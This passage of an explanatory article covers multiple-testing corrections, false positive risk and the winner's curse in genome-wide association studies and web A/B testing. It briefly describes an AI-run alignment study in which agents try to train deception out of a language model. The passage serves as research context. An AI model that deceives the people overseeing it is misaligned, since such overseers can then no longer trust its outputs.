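# Multiple-testing rules in genome-wide association studies and online A/B testing, and their use in AI-run alignment research

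## Why does running many tests produce false discoveries?

Multiple testing is the problem that arises when researchers run many tests and focus on the ones that came out well. Each test has a small chance of showing an effect that does not exist. Over thousands of tests those chances add up, and most of the promising results can be noise. Statisticians have had standard corrections since the early 1950s. Human genetics and the web industry both test on a very large scale, but they handle the problem quite differently.

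In genetics the usual design is the genome-wide association study. Researchers test hundreds of thousands or millions of positions in the DNA of a large group of people, checking separately at each position whether one variant is more common in people with a disease than in people without it. Web companies run A/B tests, which are randomised experiments in which some visitors see the current version of a page and others see a changed version, and the company compares what the two groups do. A newer method is the AI-run sweep, in which AI agents propose, carry out and score many experiments against a fixed set of measurements. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours on training a fault such as deception out of a language model, and every method the agents submitted received a score. In all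 three settings, someone picks the best results from a long list.

### One test

Suppose 10% of visitors to a website's sign-up page sign up, and a designer thinks a larger button would raise that rate. The company randomly assigns 10,000 visitors to the old page and 10,000 to the new one, and gets 1,000 sign-ups on the old page and 1,102 on the new one. The larger button may have caused the increase, or the new page may have happened to get visitors who were slightly more likely to sign up anyway.

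The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect, which here means that the button makes no difference. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. The button's p-value is 0.019, so if the button did nothing and the company repeated the experiment many times, about 19 of every 1,000 repeats would show a gap of 102 sign-ups or more in either direction. Researchers pick a significance threshold in advance, by convention 0.05, and call a result significant when its p-value is below the threshold, as the button's is.

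The p-value of 0.019 describes how well the data fit the hypothesis that the button does nothing. It doesn't mean there is a 1.9% chance that the hypothesis is true. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar) sets out this distinction as the American Statistical Association's position. The mistake is common even among people who sell testing software, and *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives examples from vendors' documentation and from books on the subject. Calculating the chance that the button does nothing also requires knowing how often buttons have an effect. The p-value also assumes that the experiment worked as intended, so a logging bug that loses some sign-ups from the old page can produce a small p-value even if the button does nothing.

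Power is the probability that a test comes out significant when there is a real effect of a stated size. Kohavi and colleagues give a rule of thumb that each group needs 16σ²/δ² people for the usual target of 80% power at a threshold of 0.05, where σ² is the variance of the measurement and δ is the smallest effect worth finding. If 10% of visitors sign up on the old page, σ² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so 10,000 visitors per page are enough to detect a rise of 1.2 percentage points, to 11.2%, with 80% power. If the new page's true sign-up rate were 10.6%, the same test would come out significant only about 29% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take four times as many visitors.

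### Many tests at once

At a significance threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty tests of changes that have no effect will give a false positive. That is tolerable for a single test. But if a company tests ten such changes, each on different visitors, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. In *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, Sargsyan (2025) calculates that this probability exceeds 64% at twenty tests and 99% at a hundred, and that an automated research system testing 2,000 false hypotheses would report about 100 false discoveries. *Interpreting a Genome-wide Association Study* (2008) notes that testing a million genetic variants at 0.05 would give 50,000 apparent associations with a disease, nearly all of them due to chance.

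A reader can't tell from a p-value of 0.019 alone whether it came from one test or was the smallest of fifty, so the American Statistical Association wants researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored.

The oldest remedy controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests (a set that someone has chosen to judge together). The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. It works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If each of m tests has a 0.05/m chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 0.05. The threshold is therefore 0.005 for ten tests and 5×10⁻⁸ for a million, the value geneticists adopted.

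The argument holds whether or not the tests are independent, but Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when they are correlated. Tests of neighbouring DNA variants are correlated because people tend to inherit those variants together.

A stricter threshold reduces a test's power. The sign-up test had 80% power to detect a rise of 1.2 points at a threshold of 0.05. With the same number of visitors, it has about 51% power at 0.005 and less than 1% at 5×10⁻⁸. A field that adopts a very strict threshold therefore needs larger samples to keep the same power.

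Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that researchers often don't need a guarantee against even one error. They proposed controlling the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, which they named the false discovery rate (FDR). The share counts as zero if no result is significant. Their procedure ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank i with a limit of (i/m) × q, where q is the FDR the researchers are willing to accept. It finds the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below its limit, and declares that result and every result with a smaller p-value significant.

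Here are ten p-values for the ten page changes, with q at 0.05. The larger button is at rank 4.

| Rank | p-value | Below 0.05 | Below Bonferroni's 0.005 | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Significant under Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | yes | yes | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | yes | yes | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | yes | no | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | yes | no | 0.020 | yes |
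| 5 | 0.032 | yes | no | 0.025 | no |
| 6 | 0.044 | yes | no | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.21 | no | no | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.38 | no | no | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.62 | no | no | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.90 | no | no | 0.050 | no |

With no correction, the company would announce six winners. Bonferroni leaves two, and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure leaves four. The p-value at rank 3 is above its own limit, but Benjamini-Hochberg still accepts that change because the button change at rank 4 is within its limit of 0.020.

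The procedure sets the highest threshold that keeps the estimated share of false positives among the accepted results at or below q. With a threshold of 0.019, the company should expect at most 10 × 0.019 = 0.19 false positives. Four results meet that threshold, so the estimated share is 0.19 / 4, or 4.8%. Raising the threshold to 0.032 would admit a fifth result but increase the estimate to 0.32 / 5, or 6.4%, which exceeds q.

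Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below q when the tests are independent. That rate is an average over many repetitions of the whole set of tests, so a particular list of four discoveries could still include two false ones.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their procedure with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. The trial compared 15 outcomes after treatment, and its published claims included a substantially lower death rate in hospital, with a p-value of 0.0095. Bonferroni's threshold for 15 tests is 0.0033, which leaves three significant results and excludes the death rate. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure adds the death rate as a fourth. The gain in power can be large. In one of their simulations, with 32 real effects of various sizes, Bonferroni found 42% of the effects and the Benjamini-Hochberg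 procedure found 65%.

Controlling the family-wise error rate still makes sense when one false positive can be the entire conclusion. Benjamini and Hochberg gave the example of several new treatments compared with a standard one, where doctors will adopt only one of those that beat it. The false discovery rate suits screening, where researchers take a batch of candidates to a confirmation stage and can tolerate a few false positives. An AI-run sweep can be either case, depending on whether its output is a shortlist or one recommended method.

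### What share of the winners is false?

The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds even if no one knows how many of the tested ideas work. Researchers who know roughly how many do can also calculate the false positive risk at an ordinary fixed threshold, which is the probability that a given significant result is false.

Suppose the sign-up company tests 1,000 changes over a few years, and its success rate, the share of tested ideas that truly have the hoped-for effect, is 10%. Then 100 changes help, and with 80% power, 80 of them come out as wins. The other 900 do nothing. The company uses a two-sided threshold of 0.05 but counts only improvements as wins, so each useless change has a 0.025 chance of looking like a win. That gives 900 × 0.025 = 22.5 false wins, which is 22% of the 102.5 total wins.

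The general formula follows from the same bookkeeping. Let π be the share of tested ideas with no effect, α the chance that an idea with no effect comes out as a win, and 1 − β the power. False wins make up a fraction απ of all tests and true wins a fraction (1 − β)(1 − π), so

false positive risk = απ / (απ + (1 − β)(1 − π)).

With α = 0.025, π = 0.9 and 1 − β = 0.8, the formula gives 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.08), or 22% again. Kohavi and colleagues derive the formula from Bayes' rule and get the same figure for a 10% success rate, which they say is the published rate at several large web companies.

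Low power raises the risk that a win is false. If the company tests on too few visitors and has only 20% power, the useless changes still produce 22.5 false wins, but only 20 good changes are detected, so the risk rises to 53%. A stricter threshold lowers the risk even though it also reduces power. If the chance of a false win drops from 0.025 to 0.005 with no extra visitors, power falls from 80% to about 60% and the risk falls to about 7%.

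The number of tests does not appear in the formula. A company that tested 10,000 changes of the same quality would have 225 false wins and 800 real ones, so 22% of its wins would still be false. A low success rate raises the risk. If 1,000 of a million DNA variants really affect a disease, and the study has 80% power for each, then a threshold of 0.05 yields 800 real associations and nearly 50,000 false ones, so 98% of the findings are wrong. The same threshold leaves a web company with a manageable problem but makes a genome-wide study useless. An organisation that scales up its testing by trying ideas it would once have thrown away also raises its risk, because its success rate falls.

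The 22% is an average over all results below the threshold, and a result that only just passes is more likely to be false than one that passes easily. The figure also assumes one attempt per idea. Kohavi and colleagues note that trying several variants, or reworking an idea until it wins, raises the risk. The calculation also needs a value for π, which is a guess in most of science, though a company with a long archive of past experiments can make a decent estimate.

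### Why winners look better than they are

Even when an effect is real, a result selected for being large or significant usually overstates it. This tendency is called the winner's curse.

Suppose the company makes ten identical copies of the sign-up page and shows each to 10,000 visitors. Every copy has a true rate of 10%, but the measured rates scatter around that with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The best of the ten will score about 10.5% on average. The best of a hundred copies will score about 10.8%, and the best of a thousand about 11.0%. Each measurement is unbiased on its own, but picking the maximum introduces an upward bias. A fresh run of the winning copy will, on average, come back at 10%. Chen and colleagues give this warning about their own headline comparison, because the AI agents' number there is the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

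A significance threshold also inflates estimates of real effects. The page whose true rate is 10.6% has a true gain of 0.6 points, but with 10,000 visitors on each side, a measured gain has to reach about 0.83 points to be significant at 0.05. This page can therefore win only if its gain is overestimated, and its winning estimate averages about 1.1 points, nearly double the true gain. For a page with a true gain of 1.2 points, where the test has 80% power, the average winning estimate is only about 12% too high.

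Published research shows the same pattern. Statistical power in neuroscience is usually between 8% and 31%, and Kohavi and colleagues cite an analysis estimating that initial findings there were inflated by 25% to 50%.

According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), which tests a correction on experiments from Meta, the bias grows with the noise and the height of the threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. Moving the sign-up test from 0.05 to Bonferroni's 0.005 therefore removes most of the false positives but raises the average exaggeration for the 1.2-point page from about 12% to about 28%, because only the luckier measurements pass. More data would help with both problems.

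An inflated score is also different from a bad choice. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes how far the selected option's estimate exceeds its true value from how much the experimenter loses by not picking the best option. With ten identical pages, the company overestimates its winner by half a point but loses nothing by launching it, since every other page would have done equally well. It does lose money if it paid for the redesign because of that half point.

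## Why did genetics adopt the threshold of 5×10⁻⁸?

Before geneticists could test the whole genome, they ran candidate-gene studies. They chose a gene with a plausible link to a disease, compared how common one or two of its variants were in patients and healthy people, and reported an association if the p-value fell below about 0.05. In depression research, for example, they would start with genes that handle serotonin. Samples of a few hundred people were normal.

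This produced a large literature, but few of its findings held up. *A comprehensive review of genetic association studies* (Hirschhorn et al., 2002) counted more than 600 reported associations between common variants and disease. Researchers had studied 166 of them three or more times, and only 6 of the 166 replicated consistently. Well over half of the other 160 were observed again at least once, which made the literature hard to interpret, because a false association could gain a few apparent confirmations. Some of these would occur by chance. If a variant has no effect and five more teams test it at a threshold of 0.05, there is a 23% probability that at least one of them gets a significant result. Selective publication probably added more, and some of the 160 may have been real effects that small samples could not detect reliably.

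Psychiatric geneticists continued candidate-gene studies for longer. Between 1991 and 2016, researchers published at least ten papers on each of eighteen candidate genes for depression. The most studied variant was a repeated stretch of DNA beside the serotonin transporter gene. After early findings about it failed to replicate, Caspi and colleagues reported that the variant mattered mainly in people who had lived through stressful events. Their paper has been cited more than 8,000 times. The studies of gene-environment interaction that followed had a median sample of 345 people. In these studies, 96% of new findings were significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate earlier ones.

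In 2019 geneticists tested all eighteen genes in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people, using eight measures of depression, five of adversity and an analysis plan registered in advance. They deliberately set a lenient threshold, dividing 0.05 by 16, the number of best-known variants (two of the genes had no single best-known variant), and ignoring the number of measures. Across more than a hundred tests of the variants' direct effects, one result passed, and about 0.4 would be expected to pass by chance. The variant that passed changed symptom scores by less than 2% per copy. None of the interactions with adversity passed. As a group, the eighteen genes had no stronger association with depression than the rest of the genome.

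Defenders of candidate genes objected that very large studies measure depression crudely. The geneticists simulated this problem and found that even if a coin toss had decided half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma, their samples would have had close to 100% power to find effects of the size that a study of 1,000 people can detect. Their crude measures also easily detected the known effect of childhood trauma, which raised the odds of depression by about 65%. The earlier findings were therefore almost certainly false positives.

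A threshold of 0.05 was too lenient for genetics because the prior odds, meaning the odds that a variant matters before anyone tests it, were so low. A significant result multiplies those odds by the power divided by the threshold, which is another way to write the false positive risk calculation. In *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) calculate that the multiplier is 16 at 80% power and a threshold of 0.05, so odds of 2 to 1 against become 8 to 1 in favour. They think 0.05 is defensible only when the odds start somewhere between evens and 10 to 1 against. *The genetic aspects of multiple sclerosis* estimates that about 100 of the 10 million common variants influence that disease, so the odds for a randomly chosen variant are about 100,000 to 1 against. A p-value just under 0.05 would shorten them only to about 6,000 to 1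 against. A biologist's hunch about a gene also shortens the odds but, judging by the record of replication, not nearly enough.

### Counting the tests

In *The Future of Genetic Studies of Complex Human Diseases* (1996), Risch and Merikangas proposed testing variants across the genome directly for association with disease, about a decade before the technology was ready. The standard method at the time was linkage analysis, which looks for stretches of DNA that affected siblings share more often than chance predicts. It had worked for diseases caused by a single gene with a large effect, such as Huntington's, but it fails when each gene has a small effect. If a variant multiplies the risk of a disease by 1.5 per copy, affected siblings share the region around it at most 51% of the time, against 50% by chance. Testing the variant itself gives a much larger signal, because a parent who carries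 one copy passes it to an affected child 60% of the time.

The drawback was that nobody knew which variants to test, so Risch and Merikangas suggested testing all of them. They assumed 100,000 human genes, with five variants in each and two versions of every variant, or a million tests in total. Bonferroni's correction for a million tests gives a threshold of 5×10⁻⁸. They then showed that association testing still needed fewer families than linkage analysis, even though this threshold was 2,000 times stricter than the one they set for linkage. For example, if the risky version has a frequency of 10% and multiplies the risk by 1.5, linkage analysis needs 67,816 families for 80% power, and the association test needs 2,218.

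The number first appeared in genetics as an assumption in a sample-size calculation. The assumption was poor, since humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes. Risch and Merikangas also remarked that a million tests was probably far more than necessary, because variants close together on a chromosome are correlated. Geneticists kept the number because later estimates, which used real genomes and counted something different, came out close to it.

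The correlation between neighbouring variants is called linkage disequilibrium. Parents pass on chromosomes in long pieces, with only a few breaks per generation, so a variant tends to stay with its neighbours for many generations. A person's version of one variant therefore usually predicts their version of the variant next to it, which lets geneticists read part of the genome and infer much of the rest. According to *Progress and promise in understanding the genetic basis of common diseases*, about 500,000 well-chosen variants cover over 80% of the common variation in people of European ancestry.

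Linkage disequilibrium also reduces the effective number of independent tests. If two variants are always inherited together, testing both gives the same p-value twice, so there is only one opportunity for a false positive. If they are inherited together most of the time, the second test adds a fraction of an opportunity. Adding these contributions over the whole genome gives the effective number of independent tests, and dividing 0.05 by that number keeps the family-wise error rate at 5%.

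Geneticists can estimate the threshold by randomly shuffling which people are labelled as having a disease. Dudbridge and Gusnanto took DNA data on 2,989 British people who had not been selected for any disease and randomly labelled half of them "cases" and the other half "controls", so any association was due to chance. They tested every variant, recorded the smallest p-value, and repeated this with new random labels, 10,000 times in all. Shuffling only the labels left each person's genome intact, which preserved the correlations between variants. The smallest p-value was below 2.2×10⁻⁷ in 5% of the shuffles, so a threshold of 2.2×10⁻⁷ would hold the family-wise error rate at 5%. This threshold corresponds to about 228,000 independent tests, fewer than the 359,000 variants in the data, because the variants are correlated.

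The figure of 228,000 covers only the variants that a particular commercial chip reads. Dudbridge and Gusnanto argue that the correction should reflect the whole genome, whatever subset of it a study reads. Otherwise, someone who tested a single variant picked at random and got p = 0.05 would need no correction, and by the usual rules the variant would be associated with the disease. They call this conclusion absurd, because there was almost no reason beforehand to expect an association. They therefore repeated the analysis on thinner and thinner subsets of the variants, fitted a curve to the results and extended it to the point where every common variant is present. That gave about 693,000 tests and a threshold of 7.2×10⁻⁸, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.3×10⁻⁸ to 8.9×10⁻⁸.

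Two other groups reached about the same threshold by different methods. The International HapMap Consortium, which mapped common variation in several populations, ran permutation tests on ten small regions it had studied in great detail. It found about 150 independent tests for every 500,000 letters of DNA. The genome has about 3 billion letters, which gives 900,000 tests and a threshold of about 5.5×10⁻⁸. Pe'er and colleagues used HapMap data in *Estimation of the multiple testing burden for genomewide association studies* (2008) and estimated a million independent tests in Europeans and twice as many in Africans.

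The agreement is reassuring because Dudbridge and Gusnanto started from sparse data on whole genomes, while the HapMap group started from dense data on a few regions. But the estimates agree only to within a factor of about 1.5, and 5×10⁻⁸ is a round number in that range. The field had widely adopted it by 2010, according to the review *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension*.

### The argument from prior odds

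In 2007, the British Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium ran one of the first large genome-wide studies, comparing 14,000 patients with seven common diseases against 3,000 shared controls. It used a threshold of 5×10⁻⁷, ten times looser than the eventual convention, which it based on the odds that a significant result is true rather than on the number of tests. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* explains that the consortium wanted a significant result to be 10 times more likely to be true than false. It assumed 50% power and about 10 disease genes among a million independent regions, which gives prior odds of 1 in 100,000. The threshold α then has to satisfy (0.5 / α) × (1/100,000) = 10, so α = 5×10⁻⁷.

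The same assumptions give the false positive risk at any other threshold. With 10 real signals in a million tests and 50% power, a study finds 5 real signals, whatever the threshold, and only the number of false ones changes:

| Threshold | Expected false hits | Expected true hits | Share of hits that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 5 | 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 5 | 99.5% |
| 5×10⁻⁶ | 5 | 5 | 50% |
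| 5×10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | 5 | 9% |
| 5×10⁻⁸ | 0.05 | 5 | 1% |

(Power stays at 50% only if the sample grows as the threshold tightens.)

The two arguments for a strict threshold can give different results, because the prior-odds argument depends on a guess about the number of real signals and Bonferroni's correction does not. If a trait has 1,000 real signals among the million variants, each with 50% power, a threshold of 5×10⁻⁷ would produce an average of half a false hit alongside 500 true ones. By the prior-odds argument, 5×10⁻⁸ is much too strict for such a trait.

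The consortium's results support the looser threshold only weakly. It reported 21 associations at single variants, and virtually all of them have since replicated. But Dudbridge and Gusnanto noted that only three of the 21 had p-values between 8×10⁻⁸ and 5×10⁻⁷, so the other 18 would have passed a strict threshold too. The consortium also followed up only regions where several neighbouring variants showed signs of association, which removes many errors. When Dudbridge and Gusnanto wrote, 10 of the first 11 replication attempts had succeeded. If the eleventh association was a false positive, the study had failed by Bonferroni's standard, which counts any false hit as a failure, yet everyone regarded it as a success. In practice, geneticists were content with 10 true findings for each false one, even as they settled on a rule meant to allow far fewer false findings.

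### What the threshold costs

A stricter threshold requires a larger sample. For 80% power, the required sample is proportional to (z + 0.84)², where z is the number of standard errors an estimate has to be from zero to count as significant. At a threshold of 0.05, z is 1.96 and (z + 0.84)² is 7.8. At 5×10⁻⁸, z is 5.45 and (z + 0.84)² is 39.6, so the study needs about five times as many people. The sign-up test that needed 10,000 visitors per page to detect a rise of 1.2 percentage points would need about 50,000 per page at 5×10⁻⁸.

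A threshold a million times stricter requires only five times the sample, because the tails of the normal distribution fall off very quickly. Tightening it further, from 5×10⁻⁸ to 5×10⁻⁹, takes about 13% more people.

Small effects increased the sample sizes needed in genetics much more than the strict threshold did, since detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Genome-wide studies of height, obesity, schizophrenia and educational attainment each grew to more than 100,000 people. Single laboratories can't recruit that many, so geneticists formed international consortia that pool the results of many studies.

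### Is 5×10⁻⁸ too strict?

The threshold is probably too strict for common variants in large samples, at least if the aim is to find as many real associations as possible. The most direct evidence comes from *Revisiting the genome-wide significance threshold for common variant GWAS* (Chen, Boehnke and colleagues, 2021), which applied several thresholds to early studies of a trait and checked the results against the largest later study of the same trait. A region counted as a true finding if the later study also found it at 5×10⁻⁸. For height, the early study had about 134,000 people and the later one about 694,000. For three blood-fat measurements (two kinds of cholesterol, and triglycerides), the early study had about 20,000 people and the later one about 189,000.

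Geneticists count findings by region, but the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is applied to individual p-values, and one real signal puts dozens of neighbouring variants below the threshold too. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues therefore first grouped correlated variants into regions and applied the procedure to only the smallest p-value from each. The table shows the numbers of true and false findings, summed over the three blood-fat measurements.

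| Rule | Height: true | Height: false | Blood fats: true | Blood fats: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p < 5×10⁻⁸ | 157 | 0 | 38 | 2 |
| p < 5×10⁻⁷ | 217 | 1 | 44 | 6 |
| p < 5×10⁻⁶ | 312 | 2 | 55 | 24 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, FDR 5% | 351 | 2 | 43 | 6 |

The later study of height found 1,100 regions, of which the early study had found about one in seven at 5×10⁻⁸. Benjamini-Hochberg would have more than doubled the number found and added two false findings. Loosening the threshold worked less well in the smaller blood-fat studies, where going from 5×10⁻⁸ to 5×10⁻⁶ added 17 real regions and 22 false ones.

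These counts make the early studies look somewhat more accurate than they were, because the later studies included the same people, and a chance result in the first sample partly carries over to the second. Chen, Boehnke and colleagues checked this with simulated traits whose true causes they knew. Of the extra height regions with p-values between 5×10⁻⁸ and 5×10⁻⁷, 93% were real. For the blood-fat traits, the figure was between 77% and 87%. With a 5% target, the Benjamini-Hochberg method had a slightly higher false discovery rate in the simulations, at 6.8% for height and 7.9% for body mass index, and it controlled errors poorly at targets of 1% and 3%. Chen and colleagues recommend the strict threshold when each follow-up is expensive, such as breeding animals to study a gene, and a looser rule when the output is a long list for further statistical analysis.

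Panagiotou and Ioannidis had raised the same issue in 2012 about associations that narrowly missed 5×10⁻⁸. They found that a substantial fraction of these "borderline" associations were genuine, though relaxing the threshold might raise the false discovery rate to as much as 50%. A rate of 50% is hard to reconcile with the height data above, but it is plausible for small studies, where real effects rarely get that close to the threshold, so false ones make up more of the borderline group.

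### Is it too loose?

The estimate of a million tests applies to common variants in people of European ancestry. African populations have a longer history of recombination, which has broken their chromosomes into shorter correlated segments, so a scan of the whole genome involves more independent tests. Pe'er and colleagues estimated two million for these populations, which would put the threshold at 2.5×10⁻⁸. *Beyond 5×10⁻⁸*, a more recent analysis of three populations, also gives a considerably stricter threshold for African populations than for European and Asian populations.

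Rare variants raise the number of independent tests further, because there are more of them and each is correlated with fewer others. Cheruiyot, Yang and McRae (2025), in *GWAS significance thresholds in large cohorts of European ancestry*, measured this in UK Biobank, a British research database of about 500,000 volunteers. They created 1,000 artificial traits with no connection to anyone's DNA, scanned the genomes of 348,501 people for each trait, and recorded the smallest p-value from each scan. The 6.1 million common variants, those whose rarer version has a frequency above 5%, were equivalent to 1.01 million independent tests, for a threshold of 4.9×10⁻⁸, almost exactly the old convention. Including every variant with a frequency above 0.1% gave 13 million variants, 5.6 million independent tests and a threshold of 8.9×10⁻⁹. A trait with a lopsided distribution, such as body mass index,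 needed 5.9×10⁻⁹, and they recommend 5×10⁻⁹ for studies that include rare variants.

Their abstract gives the old threshold a false-positive rate of 20% to 30% in such studies. This is the chance that a scan of a trait with no genetic causes produces at least one hit, not the share of published hits that are false. The chance is 22% for a normally distributed trait and 30% for the lopsided one, compared with the conventional target of 5%.

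Cheruiyot and colleagues also examined published hits for 72 real traits. On average, 18% of the associations that passed 5×10⁻⁸ failed the new threshold of 8.9×10⁻⁹. The proportion ranged from about 6% for a measure of blood sugar to 51% for a protein in urine. They call it the "false significance rate", but the term is misleading because an association can miss the stricter threshold and still be real. With 5.6 million independent tests, we should expect about 0.23 false hits per trait between the two thresholds by chance. If 18 of a trait's 100 associations fall in that range, nearly all 18 are probably real. The stricter threshold matters most for traits with few hits, where one false positive is a large share of the findings.

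Studies now use different thresholds. *Distinct genetic architecture in the tails of complex traits*, which draws on whole-genome sequences from UK Biobank, uses 2.18×10⁻¹¹ for rare variants, a Bonferroni correction for about 2.3 billion tests. *Wavelet Decomposition-Based Genomic Analysis of the Human Electrocardiogram* scanned 84 heart-signal measurements and kept the conventional 5×10⁻⁸ for each scan. The conventional threshold corrects only for the tests within one trait's scan. If a group scans 72 unrelated traits with no genetic causes, and each scan has a 5% chance of a false hit, the group has a 97% chance of at least one. Geneticists mostly accept this because a trait with real genetic causes usually produces far more true hits than false ones.

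### Thousands of hits for height

The study of 134,000 people found 157 regions significantly associated with height, and the study of 694,000 found 1,100. In 2022 Yengo and colleagues studied more than 5 million people and reported about 12,000 independent variants. Larger samples make smaller effects detectable. A study of 134,000 people has 80% power to detect a common variant that adds about 1.6 millimetres per copy, while a study of 5.4 million has the same power to detect one that adds about a quarter of a millimetre.

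At that size, a "genome-wide significant" association is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the threshold no longer picks out the variants that matter. This is also true of traits other than height. In a scan of 480,000 people, the variant with the strongest link to depression had a p-value of 6×10⁻¹⁹, but each copy of it raises the odds of depression by only 4.4%. To find the important variants, geneticists have to look at effect sizes. Samples this large also make tiny biases significant, such as those from slight differences in ancestry between patients and controls, and no p-value threshold can distinguish such a bias from a real effect.

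## What did replication cohorts add to the threshold?

A threshold of 5×10⁻⁸ protects only against chance. Geneticists therefore also expect a finding to hold in a replication cohort, a separate sample of people in which researchers test the same association. For years nobody agreed on what counted as replication. For example, researchers linked the gene DTNBP1 to schizophrenia in a set of Irish families. Other European teams reported confirming the link, but each study had found a different risk version of the gene.

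A working group convened by the US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute set out criteria for replication in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007), which geneticists usually cite as Chanock et al. The main criteria are below, each with the error it helps to prevent.

| A replication study should | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| use an independent sample | the same chance result counts twice |
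| be large enough to tell the proposed effect from no effect | a failure to replicate means little |
| measure the same trait, or a very similar one | researchers can redefine the trait until something passes |
| start with a similar population | differences in ancestry can hide a real effect or imitate one |
| test the same variant, or one that people almost always inherit with it | two different findings in one gene pass as one |
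| find an effect in the same direction and of similar size | a contradictory result counts as support |
| use the first study's genetic model first | every extra model is another chance to succeed |

The group also wanted the combined p-value from both samples to be smaller than the first study's, and wanted researchers to publish failed replications.

### Errors that a tiny p-value can't rule out

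Replication adds some protection against chance, but the strict threshold already provides most of it. Under the Wellcome Trust consortium's assumptions, the odds are about 100 to 1 in favour of a real association when a variant passes 5×10⁻⁸. If the variant then passes a one-sided test at 0.025 in a new sample with 80% power, the odds rise another 32-fold, to 3,200 to 1. Replication matters much more after a lenient first test. If a variant passes only 10⁻⁵, the odds are 2 to 1 against a real association, and a successful replication makes them 16 to 1 in favour.

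The larger benefit of replication cohorts is protection against errors that aren't due to chance. The working group warned that technical faults can produce extremely small p-values, especially when genotyping errors (misreadings of people's DNA) are more common in patients than in controls. Suppose 20% of the chromosomes in both groups carry a variant, but a laboratory processes the patients' samples separately and mistakenly records 23% for them. With 10,000 patients and 10,000 controls, the p-value is about 3×10⁻¹³, and recruiting more people the same way would make it even smaller. Another team with its own laboratory and volunteers would probably not make the same mistake. The working group also recommended checking notable variants with a second genotyping technology.

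### Two stages, analysed together

In the mid-2000s it was expensive to genotype hundreds of thousands of variants in thousands of people, so many studies worked in two stages. Researchers tested every variant in part of the sample, then genotyped only the most promising ones in the rest. They usually treated the second stage as a replication and accepted a variant only if it was significant in that stage alone. Skol and colleagues showed in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006) that analysing both stages together almost always has more power, even though the joint test needs a stricter threshold.

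Suppose a study tests a million variants in half of its people and carries forward the 10,000 or so with p-values below 0.01. A separate replication in the other half has to correct for 10,000 tests, so its threshold is 5×10⁻⁶. A joint analysis of both halves has to correct for the full million, so its threshold is 5×10⁻⁸. If a real variant's estimated effect in the whole sample would average six standard errors from zero, a one-sided replication test finds it about 41% of the time and the joint analysis about 70%. The replication test has the looser threshold, but it uses only half the people and treats a variant with a first-stage p-value of 10⁻⁷ the same as one with 0.009.

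The extra power comes with two drawbacks. Palmer and Pe’er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability*, point out that a joint estimate still includes the lucky first-stage measurement that got the variant selected, so the estimate remains too high. Any bias in the first sample also carries over into the joint p-value.

Geneticists mostly accepted less independent replication. A 2013 scan, *Genome-Wide Association of Body Fat Distribution in African Ancestry Populations*, used its follow-up samples to check that each effect had the same direction, then applied the 5×10⁻⁸ threshold to the combined data. Consortia went further and put every available cohort into the discovery analysis, which left no independent cohort for replication. *Model-based assessment of replicability for genome-wide association meta-analysis* describes this problem and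 proposes instead estimating how replicable an association is from its strength and consistency across the pooled cohorts.

### Is a separate replication still necessary?

The first published genome-wide study, in 2005, had 96 patients and 50 controls. By 2018, one study had more than a million participants. Huffman (2018), in *Examining the current standards for genetic discovery and replication*, argued that journals should stop requiring strict statistical replication for common variants in samples of hundreds of thousands.

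Her main example is a pair of studies of heart rate during and after exercise, both based on UK Biobank. Neither team could find an adequate outside cohort, because no other dataset of comparable size had both exercise tests and genetic data. One team used all 58,818 of its participants for discovery, while the other used about 40,000 for discovery and 27,000 for replication. Only half of the regions that reached genome-wide significance in the second team's full data also reached it in the discovery part, and many of the rest missed even the lenient cut-off for entering replication. Some of the missed regions, such as those near *ACHE* and *CHRM2*, were probably real, because independent data had already linked them to resting heart rate.

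Huffman adds that the halves of a split sample aren't truly independent, because the same people collected, processed and cleaned both. She also worries that a strict rule puts studies of people without European ancestry at a disadvantage, because there are few cohorts in which to replicate the findings. Until suitable cohorts exist, she would accept biological evidence, such as signs that a variant affects the activity of a relevant gene, as a "silver standard". She would be stricter about rare variants.

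The biological evidence is the weak point in this proposal. The 2007 working group had warned that it is very tempting to build a credible biological story after seeing a result, and candidate-gene research had relied on such stories for years. Huffman's argument about power is much stronger. A 5×10⁻⁸ result from several hundred thousand people is unlikely to be a fluke, and holding back 40% of the sample loses many real discoveries without protecting against shared processing errors. An outside cohort would still give a biobank study a check on bias.

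Requiring too many replications can also rule out real findings, as *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* argued in 2008. If three follow-up studies each have 80% power, a real association will replicate in all three only 51% of the time.

### How often do the findings replicate?

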